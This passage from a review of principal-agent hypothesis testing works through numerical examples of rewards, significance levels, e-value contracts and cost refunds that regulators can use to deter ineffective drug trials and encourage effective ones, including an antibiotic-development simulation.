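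Equal rewards are optimal when k is below about 0.10, because a low search cost makes the expert's failure to present proof informative. At k = 0.1, the principal pays 0.158 for either kind of proof. An expert who thinks the task is suitable with probability 0.6 looks for proof that it is, with q = 0.95. If he finds none, the probability that it is suitable falls to 0.08, and the principal rejects the task. She needs his initial report to interpret his silence, since an expert who started with the opposite belief would have looked for the opposite proof.

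When search costs more, she learns less from silence and should reward only one kind of proof. At the point where she switches, the reward rises from 0.161 to 0.185, but the chance that she has to pay it falls from 0.734 to 0.449. Experts who doubt that the task is suitable now look for proof that it is, which would change her decision, but so do experts who already think it suitable. At k = 0.4, she pays 0.072 for this proof, and if an expert's initial belief is above about 0.525, she accepts the task whether or not he finds it. She still has to pay him if he does, because she can't remove his reward without removing everyone else's.

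Zou leaves experts who care about the decision, such as applicants who gain from approval, to future research.

### What preregistration adds to payments

Preregistration requires a researcher to describe a test before running it, and it can work even without enforcement. *Pre-registration and private experimentation* (Schnakenberg, Montgomery and Little) shows that when hidden repetition is most severe, a researcher does better in equilibria that limit his ability to repeat tests, and that announcing a plan tends to select such an equilibrium. *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) treats the plan as part of a mechanism, because a decision-maker who receives only selected statistics can't implement every rule she might want.

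Felgenhauer shows that registration can encourage fabrication. In his example, a true claim and a false one are equally likely, a test costs 0.15 and faking a result costs 0.75. Publication is worth 1 to the researcher if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false. Without registration, the researcher runs up to four tests and then gives up. If registration limits him to one, he fakes a result if that test fails, because he still thinks the claim might be true and expects to gain 0.01 by faking. The journal gains 1 from publishing a true claim and loses 1 from publishing a false one, so its expected value falls from 0.204 to 0. If faking cost 0.80, registration would raise that value to 0.300. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025) similarly finds that a costly experiment with a fixed plan can be better than a cheaper study whose findings the researcher can manipulate.

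To pay an agent per sample, the principal needs a reliable count of the samples he takes. If she pays 0.03 for every result she sees, an agent who wants approval will often give up the fee to hide an unfavourable result. If he must instead register each sample before taking it, and she counts a missing result as unfavourable and pays only for results he delivers, then hiding a result loses him the fee without improving her opinion of the project. She still needs an independent laboratory or an audit to stop him from inventing results.

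Payments can also keep an agent testing when public results would discourage him. In the product example, the agent with little to lose from a bad product stopped after one year because a second year of public testing would have lowered his expected payoff by 0.0625. The principal can pay him that amount to complete the second year. She would pay only when the first year produced no proof, so her expected payment is 0.018, and her value rises to 0.786. This is more than she gets from hidden tests or random inspection, but she can offer the payment only if she can verify that he ran the tests.

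## Rewards that deter agents with ineffective products, 2016 to 2026

In most of the models so far, the principal knows what a sample costs the agent, what approval is worth to him, and how likely his project is to be good. A regulator who faces thousands of possible applicants may know much less, but she can still use the fact that testing costs them money. If bad projects pass rarely enough, an agent who knows his project is bad won't pay to test it.

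### A test level set by cost and profit

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, used this idea to set the level of a test, which is the highest chance a bad project has of passing. If a trial costs c and approval is worth b, an agent who knows his project is bad expects to gain at most b times the level, minus c. The principal deters him by setting the level no higher than c/b.

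Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. At the usual significance level of 5 per cent, a company with a useless drug expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. A level of 10 per cent would be just strict enough to deter it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million at the 5 per cent level, and the regulator would have to lower the level to 1 per cent.

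A regulator who guards against the worst case would have to reject everything if agents submitted bad projects regardless of her test, because any usable test passes some of them. In Tetenov's model, she can approve some projects because agents never submit the bad ones. A regulator with a definite belief about the pool of possible projects should be a little more lenient, which lets in some slightly harmful projects but allows more good ones to pass. Her best standard approaches Tetenov's as the share of bad projects in the pool approaches one. She can't easily estimate this share from past applications, because the existing standard has kept many bad projects away.

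Repeated testing is less harmful here than in the models of selective reporting. An agent who expects to lose money on one trial of a bad project also expects to lose money on a series of trials, even if he reports only the best result.

Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimated the deterrent level for a typical drug at 14.9 per cent. This is the average cost of the last phase of trials, $119.2 million, divided by the value of approval, about $802 million. The estimate of approval's value is the average research spending per approved drug, which earlier work had found to be close to average profit. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earned 5.5 times the average, so their deterrent level is 2.7 per cent. A single test at 5 per cent would therefore deter a company with a typical useless drug but not one with a useless drug that could become a bestseller.

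### Agents who are unsure

Few companies know for certain that their drug is useless. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, proves that the same significance level also protects the regulator from companies that are unsure whether their drug works, if test results are normally distributed and the company's profit does not rise at an increasing rate with the drug's effect.

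A counterexample shows why the condition on profit matters. Approval is worth 0 to the agent if the drug's effect is −1, 1 if it is 0, and 10 if it is +1. A trial costs 0.5, so the deterrent level is 50 per cent and the regulator approves after any positive result. An agent who thinks the effect is −1 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1 expects a profit of 0.34, because approval is worth so much if the effect is +1. The regulator, whose payoff equals the effect of an approved drug, expects to lose 0.06.

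The problem is worse if a drug either works or does not. Suppose the $100 million drug is tested at a level of 10 per cent and drugs that work always pass. An agent who gives his drug a 1 per cent chance of working expects to gain $0.9 million, so he enters. Of the approved drugs from such agents, 91 per cent would be useless. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, therefore advise setting the level strictly below the ratio of cost to profit.

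The principal can then infer something about the agent's belief from the decision to enter. At a level of 5 per cent, the agent covers his cost only if his overall chance of approval is at least 10 per cent, which requires the probability that his drug is useless to be 0.947 or less. The chance that his drug is both useless and approved is then at most 0.947 × 0.05 = 0.047, so at most 47 per cent of approved drugs are useless. At a level of 1 per cent, the limit falls to 9 per cent. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) proves limits of this kind for agents who dislike risk and whose profit is uncertain. Such agents need better prospects before they enter, so their entry is stronger evidence that their drugs work.

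### Rewards that grow with the evidence

A regulator could also give a company a larger share of the market when its evidence is stronger. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) calls such an arrangement a statistical contract. The principal announces a menu of rewards that depend on the data. The agent pays a cost C, picks a reward from the menu and runs the trial.

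Let R be the reward, which can't be negative, and let C be the agent's cost. An agent with a bad project makes no profit on average if the mean of R is at most C when the project is bad. R/C then has a mean of at most 1 and is an e-value. So the principal deters such agents exactly when every reward on the menu is an e-value multiplied by C. If projects can be bad in many ways, the condition must hold for each of those ways.

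In the running example, suppose the entry cost is 10 and the principal pays 20 after a favourable result and 5 after an unfavourable one. A bad project gives a favourable result one time in three, so it earns 20/3 + 10/3 = 10 on average and the agent breaks even. A good project earns 15 on average. Tetenov's test is the special case with one fixed prize, b. A bad project wins it with probability equal to the test's level, so its expected prize is at most the entry cost C exactly when the level is at most C/b.

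The principal doesn't need to know how likely the project is to be good or how the agent feels about risk. She can offer every e-value, which attracts as many agents as any deterrent menu could, because adding an option never makes an agent less willing to participate. But the agent's attitude to risk affects which reward he chooses. In the example, a reward of 30 after a favourable result and nothing otherwise also deters bad projects, and it pays 20 on average for a good one. An agent who cares only about average profit prefers it to the 20-or-5 reward.

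A cautious agent with an effective product might refuse the 30-or-nothing reward if it were the only one offered. Suppose he has 11 in total and his utility is the logarithm of his wealth. He expects a profit of 10 but has a one-in-three chance of ending with only 1, so he refuses. He would accept the 20-or-5 reward, although its expected profit is only 5.

The scheme also requires the principal to know the cost of entry. If she bases the rewards on a cost of 10 but the trial costs 6, an agent with a bad project can gain 4 on average.

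### Contracts that continue from sample to sample

Chugg and colleagues extend these contracts to an agent who samples repeatedly and can stop at any time. The principal announces an entry cost, a menu of reward rules, and perhaps a stopping rule, such as a deadline. The agent pays the entry cost once and picks a reward rule. After each sample, the contract updates his total reward, and he decides whether to continue. Some reward rules also let him adjust how strongly the next result will affect the reward, but only before he sees that result.

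The principal may defer payment until the end or pay in increments. If the principal defers payment, the promised reward may rise and fall with the evidence, but a total paid in increments can't fall because the agent keeps whatever he has received.

Chugg and colleagues call a contract null-deterring if an agent with a bad project can't profit on average under any stopping rule. A reward can be a rescaled e-value at every fixed date and still not meet this condition. Suppose the principal paid 20 or 5 depending only on the latest sample. An agent with a bad project would earn 10 on average at any fixed date, but could wait for a favourable result and collect 20 for certain.

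For deferred payment, Chugg and colleagues prove that a contract is null-deterring if and only if each reward, divided by the entry cost, is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the agent stops. In the running example, the odds that the project is good can serve as this measure because they start at 1. The principal pays 10 times the odds at which the agent stops. An agent with a bad project who waits for odds of 8 collects 80 if he reaches them, but the probability of that is 1/8, so his expected reward is 10, which only covers his entry cost.

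### A budget for milestone payments

When rewards are paid in increments, an agent never loses money by staying, so the principal only has to check the total the agent could eventually receive. A contract is null-deterring exactly when the expected total is at most the entry cost for every kind of bad project. Paying 10 times the highest evidence level reached so far would violate this condition. Each doubling of that level would add 5 to the expected reward of a bad project, so with unlimited testing the expected reward would be infinite.

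The principal can instead promise a fixed payment when the evidence first reaches each of several levels. By Ville's inequality, a bad project reaches level a with probability at most 1/a, so a payment of r at that level costs at most r/a on average. The contract is null-deterring if these r/a amounts add up to no more than the entry cost.

For example, let the entry cost be 10, and let the principal pay 100 when the evidence reaches 20 and a further 500 when it reaches 100. Then

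100/20 + 500/100 = 5 + 5 = 10,

which uses up the whole budget. The later payment is five times as large but costs no more, because a bad project is a fifth as likely to earn it.

In the running example, the evidence level only doubles or halves, so it first exceeds 20 at 32 and first exceeds 100 at 128. A bad project therefore earns at most 100/32 + 500/128 = 7.0 on average. The principal could use the slack to raise the payments to 160 at level 32 and 640 at level 128. A good project reaches these levels after 15 and 21 samples on average, and is certain to reach both if the agent continues long enough.

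The same budget can cover payments that rise smoothly. Let A(y) be the total paid, as a multiple of the entry cost, once the highest evidence level has been y. The contract is null-deterring if A never falls and

∫₁^∞ A(y)/y² dy ≤ 1.

The function A(y) = ½√y, for example, meets this condition. With an entry cost of 10, the agent receives 5 after the first sample, whatever the result, and a total of 50 if the level reaches 100. Bad projects also receive the guaranteed 5, so it uses half the budget. Milestones at high levels pay more for good projects that the agent can afford to test for a long time.

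The budget limits the agent's profit but not the harm to the principal. If the reward is a licence to sell a drug, the principal still has to consider how much harm a useless drug does for each dollar of sales. The contract also does not deter an agent who thinks his project is probably bad. With the payments of 100 and 500, free sampling after entry and no discounting, he profits on average if his project has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of being good.

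### When the agent stops

In the deferred contract, the agent faces a stopping problem like Wald's. He can work backwards to find the highest payoff he can expect at each point (the Snell envelope), and he stops when collecting now is worth that much. The entry cost is sunk, so it affects his decision only through the scale of the rewards.

Chugg and colleagues find an exact stopping rule for an agent who values a reward by its logarithm, discounts for delay and can't adjust how the reward is determined. He should stop when the reward first reaches a fixed level. Suppose the entry cost is 1, the agent knows that his project is good, and the delay from each sample reduces the payment's value by 10 per cent. Each doubling of the reward adds one unit to its base-2 logarithm. After discounting for delay, one unit received at the next doubling is worth 0.785 now.

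At a reward of 8 he has 3 units, and waiting for 16 is worth 0.785 × 4 = 3.14, so he continues. At 16 he has 4 units, and waiting for 32 is worth 0.785 × 5 = 3.92, so he stops. If each sample reduced the value of payment by 20 per cent, he would stop at a reward of 4. With a 10 per cent discount, an agent who cared only about the average reward would never stop, because the reward for a good project grows by 50 per cent per sample on average. The principal would then need her own stopping rule.

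With incremental payment, the agent has no reason to leave, but he may be able to choose how boldly to bet on each result. In one simulation, a good project succeeded in 70 per cent of trials and a bad one in at most half. The bet with the fastest long-run growth multiplied the evidence by 1.4 after a success and by 0.6 after a failure. With a 10 per cent discount per sample and most of the budget on the highest milestone, this bet earned 63 per cent as much as the best adaptive plan, and a bolder fixed bet earned 87 per cent. With a discount of 0.5 per cent per sample, all the fixed bets earned at least 98 per cent as much.

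Some effective agents are too impatient to enter. In the running example, each result doubles or halves the evidence, and a good project gives a favourable result two times in three. An agent in this example can't profit from any contract within the budget if his payoffs lose a third or more of their value with each sample, even if he knows that his project is good.

### One entry cost or a cost for each stage

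The agent in these contracts pays the principal nothing for further samples. He may still have other costs, such as treating patients, but the rewards don't compensate him for them. These costs make a bad project even less profitable, so the contracts still deter agents with bad projects, but the costs can also deter agents with good ones.

Bates and colleagues had already proposed a staged contract that treats these costs as investments. At each stage, the agent may withdraw part of the licence he has earned so far. If he pays for another stage, the contract adds that cost to the remaining licence and multiplies the sum by an e-value.

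Suppose there are two stages that cost 5 each, and the e-value is 2 after a favourable result and ½ after an unfavourable one. After one favourable result, the licence is worth 5 × 2 = 10. If the agent pays another 5 and the second result is also favourable, the licence is worth (10 + 5) × 2 = 30. Under the single-cost contract, he would have paid all 10 at the outset, and two favourable results would have given him 40 because both would have multiplied the whole sum. But with separate costs, he can save the second 5 if the first result is unfavourable. A bad project earns back on average exactly what the agent has spent, whatever the amount, so the reward depends directly on the cumulative sampling cost.

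This contract needs a fixed number of stages. If the agent could pay for new stages forever, his running losses would have no limit, and the theorem that rules out a profitable stopping plan would need further conditions to apply. Chugg and colleagues avoid the problem by charging once, so the agent can never lose more than the entry cost under the contract.

### Getting effective agents to enter and tell the truth

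A principal can deter agents with ineffective products by offering no reward, but this also deters agents with effective ones. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) also requires that every agent with an effective product expects a profit and does best by reporting the product's true effect before the trial.

Ordinary likelihood-ratio rewards fail the second requirement. Suppose the trial gives one normally distributed result with a standard deviation of 1, and the true effect is also 1. The agent reports an effect m, and the principal pays him his cost times the ratio of the result's likelihood under m to its likelihood under no effect. His expected payment is 2.7 times his cost if he reports the truth, 7.4 times if he reports 2, and 20 times if he reports 3.

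Letting the agent report the standard deviation as well as the effect can make even a useless product profitable. If he claims an effect of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 when the true values are 0 and 1, his expected reward is 1.55 times his cost.

Ramdas solves the problem by rewarding results that are closer to the reported effect than to zero. In a simple version, the principal multiplies the agent's cost by 1 + k(x − m) − k(x), where x is the result, m is the reported effect and k(u) = exp(−u²/2). An agent with a true effect of 1 then expects 1.16 times his cost if he reports it honestly and only 1.00 times if he reports 2. Reporting honestly is best whatever the standard deviation, so the agent doesn't need to know it. His expected profit is small in this version, but Ramdas shows how to combine truthful reports with rewards that grow as evidence accumulates.

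These guarantees assume that agents care only about their average payout, that the cost is fixed, and that the principal can verify the trial. Ramdas leaves open the case in which the agent chooses both his report and when to stop. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025), the agent instead reports how likely his project is to be good by choosing from a menu of approval thresholds, costs and rewards.

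### A minimum expected benefit

Tetenov's rule bases the test on a cost and a profit that companies have reason to misstate. Adusumilli and Vemulapati (2026), in *Designing persuasive experiments*, propose a rule that uses neither. The regulator sets a minimum expected benefit to society, and the company may run any trial design that meets it. They suggest setting the minimum at the benefit of a conventional trial of fixed size.

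In the running project, the odds start even, each sample costs the agent 0.05, and approval is worth 1 to him and either 1 or −3 to the principal. A fixed trial of six samples, with approval at odds of 4:1 or better, is worth 0.190 to her and 0.090 to him. If she requires only that his design be worth 0.190 to her, his best design is worth 0.235 to him. He quits at 1:8 and, before testing begins, chooses the approval standard at random, with probability 0.47 of 8:1 and 4:1 otherwise. He would prefer to quit on reaching 1:4, but promising to continue to 1:8 makes the design worth more to her, which lets him use the easier standard more often.

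Adusumilli and Vemulapati prove that when prior beliefs about the treatments' effects follow a normal distribution, the best design always divides patients between treatments to give the most precise comparison, whatever the company's preferences. If the company gains a fixed amount from approval, the design requires weaker evidence for approval than it would without that bias. In a numerical study based on past clinical trials, their designs needed over 48 per cent fewer patients on average than conventional trials with the same social benefit, and saved companies nearly $6 million.

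The rule requires the agent to commit to the whole design, whereas McClellan's agent can leave at any time. It also assumes that both sides start with the same belief. If the agent in the example privately knew that the odds were 1:2 instead of 1:1, he would still expect a profit of 0.11 from the same design, but the principal would lose 0.046 on average.

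## Refunding part of the total cost of trials, 2026

Tetenov's test and the contracts that followed it use the cost of testing to keep bad projects away, but that cost can also deter good ones. Suppose a sample in the running example costs 0.12 instead of 0.05, with approval still at odds of 8:1. Testing until the odds reach 8:1 or fall to 1:2 is then worth 0.30 − 2.8 × 0.12 = −0.036 to the agent, so he never starts, and the principal loses research that would have been worth 0.167 to her. If she has money, she can pay for part of the testing.

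### Three ways to pay for samples

The principal can pay a fixed sum per sample, refund a share of all the agent's costs, or refund a share of them only if the project wins approval. Each changes his next choice differently. Take any plan he might follow from now on. Let q be its chance of approval and m the average number of further samples. Let w be the same average when only the samples on paths that end in approval count. If he has already spent C, continuing is better than quitting by

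q − (c − s)m, if she pays a sum s per sample;

q − (1 − σ)cm, if she refunds a share σ of all costs;

q(1 + εC) + εcw − cm, if she refunds a share ε on approval.

The first two are equivalent when every sample costs the same. For instance, refunding one sixth of a cost of 0.12 is the same as paying 0.02. The two differ when the agent can choose the size of a trial. If the payment per patient exceeds his cost per patient, he profits from every patient he adds and will choose the largest trial allowed. A refund of less than the full cost always leaves him paying part of the cost.

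If the payment per sample covers the whole cost, the agent has no reason to stop sampling. If the payment is higher than the cost, the agent also makes a profit on every inconclusive sample.

Past spending, C, appears only in the third formula. Once the agent has spent 0.6, refunding half of that on approval raises his prize from 1 to 1.3. If he quits, he loses his chance of the extra 0.3 as well as the original prize.

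### Getting the agent to start

The next table compares the principal's options when a sample costs 0.12.

| Standard and payment | Agent quits at | Expected payment | Agent's value | Principal's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8:1, no payment | Does not start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8:1, 0.02 per sample | 1:2 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.111 |
| 8:1, 0.07 per sample | 1:4 | 0.356 | 0.181 | −0.114 |
| 8:1, a third of all costs on approval | 1:2 | 0.055 | 0.019 | 0.111 |
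| 4:1, no payment | 1:2 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.071 |

A payment of 0.02 per sample reduces the agent's net cost to 0.10, which is low enough for him to start. The principal gets research worth 0.167 for an expected payment of 0.056. She could pay as little as 0.013 per sample, at which he would break even, and her net value would then be 0.131.

A payment of 0.07 per sample reduces his net cost to 0.05, so he keeps testing until the odds reach 1:4, as he did when samples cost 0.05. This is a bad bargain for her for two reasons. The extra testing costs 0.274 on average, but the extra approvals are worth only 0.211 to the two of them together. She also pays 0.07 each for samples he would have taken for a much smaller payment.

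A refund paid only on approval must cover the same shortfall of 0.036, so it costs the principal no less. The agent starts only if the refund covers at least about 22 per cent of the total cost of trials. Approved projects take 4.6 samples on average, so this share pays him an average of 0.12 when he succeeds and nothing when he fails.

She could instead approve at 4:1, the highest standard in these steps that the agent would accept without payment. She would then approve a bad project with probability 0.143 instead of 0.067, and her value would be 0.071. The agent prefers this option. Someone who counted both sides' gains equally would also prefer it, because the joint value is 0.197, compared with 0.131 under the small payment.

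The lower standard has another drawback if the agent knows more than the principal. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* points out that it leads agents to run more trials of products that are less likely to work. Suppose the principal still judges the project from even odds, while the agent privately holds a different belief. With an approval standard of 8:1 and no payment, he starts only if he thinks the project is good with probability at least 0.61. This threshold falls to 0.44 if she pays him 0.02 per sample, and to 0.17 if she instead lowers the standard to 4:1 without paying him. If an agent at the threshold wins approval, the true odds that the project is good are 6.3:1 with the payment and 0.8:1 with the lower standard, while the principal needs 3:1 to break even.

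### When past spending matters

An agent who receives a fixed sum per sample treats two histories alike if they lead to the same odds, but with a refund on approval, he may quit after one and continue after the other.

Suppose the odds have fallen to 1:2 and he considers testing until they reach 8:1 or fall to 1:4. The chance of approval is 0.194, and he would take 3.26 more samples at a cost of 0.391. With a 50 per cent refund on approval, the third formula becomes

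0.194(1 + 0.5C) + 0.081 − 0.391 = −0.117 + 0.097C,

which is positive once C exceeds about 1.20. He therefore quits if he reaches 1:2 after nine samples, having spent 1.08, and continues if he reaches it after eleven, having spent 1.32. The table gives the smallest refund that would keep him testing at 1:2.

| Samples taken so far | Spent so far | Refund on approval needed to keep him |
|---|---|---|
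| 1 | 0.12 | Even 100% is not enough |
| 3 | 0.36 | 85% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.84 | 61% |
| 9 | 1.08 | 53% |
| 11 | 1.32 | 47% |

Continuing is rational here because the money already spent has raised the prize, though to an outside observer it looks like the sunk-cost fallacy.

The principal may not want the agent to keep testing. The smallest refund that keeps him testing leaves him with an expected gain of zero, so she bears the whole difference between what the extra tests cost and what they are worth, a loss of 0.090 in this example. She would gain if approval were worth much more to her than to him, which is the case the 2026 scheme addresses. McClellan's principal keeps the agent testing by lowering the approval standard after bad results, whereas a refund raises the prize as he spends, whatever the results.

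### A series of trials with a refund on approval

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) build a full approval procedure around such a refund in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, first circulated in May and revised in October. A company has a product with an unknown success rate θ, such as the share of patients who recover. The regulator wants to approve the product only if θ is at least some baseline, perhaps the success rate of the existing treatment. She announces a refund share ε in advance, and the procedure then runs as follows.

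1. The company chooses how many patients to enrol in the next trial, up to a maximum, or quits.
2. It pays for the trial, and both sides see how many patients recovered.
3. The regulator turns the result into an e-value and multiplies it by the evidence from earlier trials.
4. If the total reaches a fixed level, she approves the product and pays the refund. Otherwise the company chooses again, until it has used all its permitted trials.

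With a baseline of 0.5, each recovery multiplies the evidence by 1.46 and each failure multiplies it by 0.54. These average to 1, so the evidence for a product at the baseline does not grow on average. The regulator approves the product if the evidence reaches 20. For a product below the baseline, the probability of this is at most 1/20, however the company chooses its trials. In a trial of 79 patients, 52 recoveries bring the evidence to 20.3, which is enough for approval. With 51 recoveries, the evidence is 7.5, and the company can continue from there in a second trial. With 45, it is 0.02, and a second trial would have to multiply it about a thousandfold to reach 20.

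Let C now be the total the company has spent when the procedure ends, and let ρ_A and ρ_S be the values of approval to the company and to society. The payoffs are

- for the company, ρ_A − (1 − ε)C if the product wins approval and −C if it does not;
- for the regulator, ρ_S − εC if the product wins approval and 0 if it does not.

A company that knows its product is below the baseline gains very little from a refund paid on approval, because it will rarely collect it. In the antibiotic example below, approval is worth $240 million and any trial costs at least $49 million. Even if the regulator refunded all costs on approval, such a company would expect to lose at least $34 million by starting a trial. Its 1-in-20 chance at $240 million is worth $12 million, but 19 times in 20 it would lose $49 million or more. If the regulator refunded 80 per cent of costs whether or not the product succeeded,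 the cheapest trial would cost the company less than $10 million, which it might pay for the same chance at approval.

### How the company plans its trials

The company starts with a Beta distribution over θ, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate with two numbers, α and β. The distribution's average is α/(α + β). After a trial with X recoveries among n patients, α rises by X and β by n − X. α and β also determine the regulator's evidence, since they record all the recoveries and failures so far.

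In Wald's problem the belief was enough to determine the best choice. Here the company's choice also depends on C, now its spending so far, and on how many trials remain. Its value before a trial is

V(α, β, C) = max { 0, maxₙ ( −c(n) + E[next] ) },

where c(n) is the cost of a trial with n patients. If the trial leads to approval, "next" is ρ_A + ε(C + c(n)). If it does not, "next" is the value V at the updated α, β and C, with one trial fewer left.

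The company can solve this by dynamic programming, working backwards from the last permitted trial to find the best trial size for every combination of α, β and C it might face. The number of combinations is finite because each trial has a maximum size. If a trial costs a fixed amount plus an amount per patient, the company doesn't have to store C separately, since the numbers of trials and patients so far determine it.

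Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that V never falls when α or C rises and never rises when β rises. For given α and C, the company quits once β passes a threshold, which rises with α. Because V never falls when C rises, a company that would continue after spending a certain amount would also continue with the same evidence after spending more.

### Finding the best refund

For any fixed plan of testing and quitting, the company's expected payoff is

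(its payoff without a refund) + εA,

where A is the average amount it spends on paths that end in approval. This is a straight line in ε. The company picks the best plan at each ε, so its payoff follows the upper edge of finitely many straight lines. That edge is continuous, consists of straight pieces and curves upward, for the same reason that V did in Wald's problem.

The regulator's payoff from a fixed plan is

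ρ_S × (chance of approval) − εA,

which falls as ε rises, because she pays more for the same behaviour. It can improve only where the company switches to another plan. The best refund is therefore either zero or one of the switching points.

The abstract describes social utility, which is the regulator's payoff, as piecewise linear and convex in the refund. The proofs establish convexity only for the company's payoff, and the running example shows that it can fail for the regulator's. With c = 0.12 and a refund on approval, the regulator gets 0 for any share below 22 per cent, because the company doesn't start. Her payoff jumps to 0.131 at 22 per cent and then falls to about 0.083 at 50 per cent, whereas a convex function can't rise and then fall. The method for finding the best refund doesn't need the regulator's payoff to be convex.

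At a switching point, the company is indifferent between two plans, so the regulator's gain or loss from the switch equals the change in their joint payoff. In the running example, the jump of 0.131 is the whole joint value of the research.

To find the switching points, the regulator solves the company's problem for the lowest and highest refunds she would consider. Each solution gives a straight line, and she solves the problem again where the two lines cross. If no other plan does better there, the company switches directly from one plan to the other, and she records her own payoff at that point. If another plan does better, that plan gives a new line, and she repeats the search on either side.

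Suppose the principal in the running example refunds at most 30 per cent. With no refund, the agent's best plan is to stay out, which gives a line at 0. With a 30 per cent refund, his best plan gives the line −0.036 + 0.166ε, after rounding. The two lines cross at a refund of 22 per cent. No other plan does better at that point, so 22 per cent is the best refund.

If the regulator doesn't know the company's initial belief, she can use averages over the beliefs she thinks possible. She still announces a single share.

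### Antibiotics

Artola Velasco and colleagues tested the procedure in simulations of antibiotic development. Companies have little reason to develop antibiotics, because treatments are short, prices are low and doctors hold back new drugs to slow resistance. Antibiotics fell from 13 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved in 1980 to 4 per cent in the 2000s.

In the main case, the company expects sales with a present value of $240 million. A trial costs $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and the company may run up to four trials of at most 200 patients each. Four full trials would cost $248 million, more than the drug would earn. The company initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the regulator knows this. The baseline success rate is 0.5, and the drug's true rate is 0.65. Approval is worth $2 billion to society.

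The best refund is 10.8 per cent. The company begins with a trial of 79 patients, which costs $54 million, so the regulator pays $5.8 million if that trial succeeds. Compared with the same series of trials without a refund, social utility rises by about 5.5 per cent, and the chance that the company quits falls by about 22 per cent.

The gains are larger when the comparison is with a single trial of up to 800 patients. The refunded series has 50 to 60 per cent more social utility than a single trial without a refund, and over 35 per cent more than a single trial with its own best refund. In the October version, the abstract gives only the second figure, while the conclusion gives "up to 60%", which is relative to a single trial without a refund.

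Most of the improvement therefore comes from letting the company test in stages, and the refund adds a little more. The company can risk $54 million on a first trial and decide later whether to spend more, and a result that falls just short doesn't end the project.

The results change considerably with the assumptions. In the table, a company's information is worth only a few patients if its belief is vague and 160 or more if its belief is firm.

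| Change to the main case | Best refund | Gain over a single trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | Over 35% |
| Trials cost $100 million plus $100,000 per patient | 55.1% | Over 20% |
| Company vaguely expects a success rate of 0.4 | About 40% | Over 40% |
| Company vaguely expects 0.8 | 0 | Over 18% |
| Company firmly expects 0.65 | 23.4% | Small if society values the drug far more than the company does |
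| Company firmly expects 0.81 | 0 | Over 90% |
| Regulator uses a more flexible test | 2.7% | At most 15% |

In each row, the single trial also has its own best refund. The company needs no refund if approval is worth $5,000 million to it. If the company starts out more pessimistic than in the third row, no refund persuades it to begin.

A company with a firm but overoptimistic belief produces more social utility than one whose firm belief is correct. The regulator's payoff excludes the company's costs, so she gains when the company tests more than is in its own interest.

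The last row weakens the headline figures most. The test in the main case in effect compares the baseline with a success rate of 0.73, which is higher than the drug's actual 0.65. A drug with a rate between 0.50 and 0.62 meets the regulator's requirement, but under this test the evidence for it tends to shrink as the trials get larger. The more flexible test spreads its bets over all success rates above the baseline and detects modest improvements more often. Staged trials have a much smaller advantage under the flexible test, so part of their original gain probably came from compensating for a test that suited this drug poorly.

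### Known costs, public results and a single rate

To set the best refund, the regulator has to know what trials cost and what approval is worth to the company, and small errors can change the result considerably. The best share is 10.8 per cent in the main case, but it falls to 1.7 per cent if approval is worth 5 per cent more to the company and rises to 21.9 per cent if it is worth 5 per cent less. Even so, each of the 5 per cent errors that Artola Velasco and colleagues tried lowers social utility by less than 1 per cent, because ten percentage points of a $100 million programme is $10 million, which is small compared with a social benefit of $2,000 million. There would be less room for error if the funder had a tight budget or the drug had a smaller benefit.

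Companies would also have a reason to overstate their costs. Under a 50 per cent refund, each extra dollar a company reports brings it 50 cents if the product wins approval. A fixed sum per sample avoids this problem, because the principal only has to count samples. But a refund on approval gives the agent no reason to run pointless tests for the money, since he must pay for them first and gets back at most a share.

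Both sides see every result in this model. If the company could hide or invent results, the refund would give it more reason to cheat the more it had spent. In the running example, a company that has spent 0.6 gains 1.3 from an approval won by cheating if there is a 50 per cent refund, and 1 if there is no refund.

Using a single rate is a further limitation. The best refund in the table is zero for an optimistic company and about 40 per cent for a pessimistic one, so a regulator who faces both must either pay optimists for trials they would have run anyway or lose the pessimists. Artola Velasco and colleagues suggest that she could learn about the company's belief from the trials it chooses, but they leave this to future work. A single rate also applies to all spending, so the prize keeps growing during a long and unpromising series of trials. A cap on the refund would limit this growth.

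The comparison with a single trial also ignores time, which favours the staged procedure, because four trials in a row would take longer than one and patients would wait longer for a drug that works.

The regulator's payoff is harder to defend. She gains ρ_S from every approval, whether the drug is excellent, barely adequate or does not work. Only the limit on false approvals protects patients. In the main antibiotic case, the flaw in her payoff probably matters little. Half of the possible success rates are below the baseline, and at most 5 per cent of drugs with such rates are approved, so at most 2.5 per cent of all drugs are both inadequate and approved. The share could be larger if most candidate drugs were inadequate.

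With such a payoff, the regulator also can't choose the approval standard sensibly. Suppose the principal in the running example valued every approval at 1. Approving at 8:1 with the smallest sufficient payment would be worth 0.264 to her, and approving at 4:1 without payment would be worth 0.357. She would do best to approve every project immediately without testing, which would be worth 1.

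## What experiments and drug-trial data show, 2007 to 2026

The antibiotic results for the refund scheme come from simulations in which the company responds to money exactly as the theory assumes, but real agents may not. The clearest evidence on how people respond to a payment rule comes from laboratory experiments, where researchers can assign the rule at random. Evidence on drug companies comes mostly from records of trials and approvals, where the rules were not assigned at random, so a pattern that fits a model may have another cause.

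### Paying people to explore

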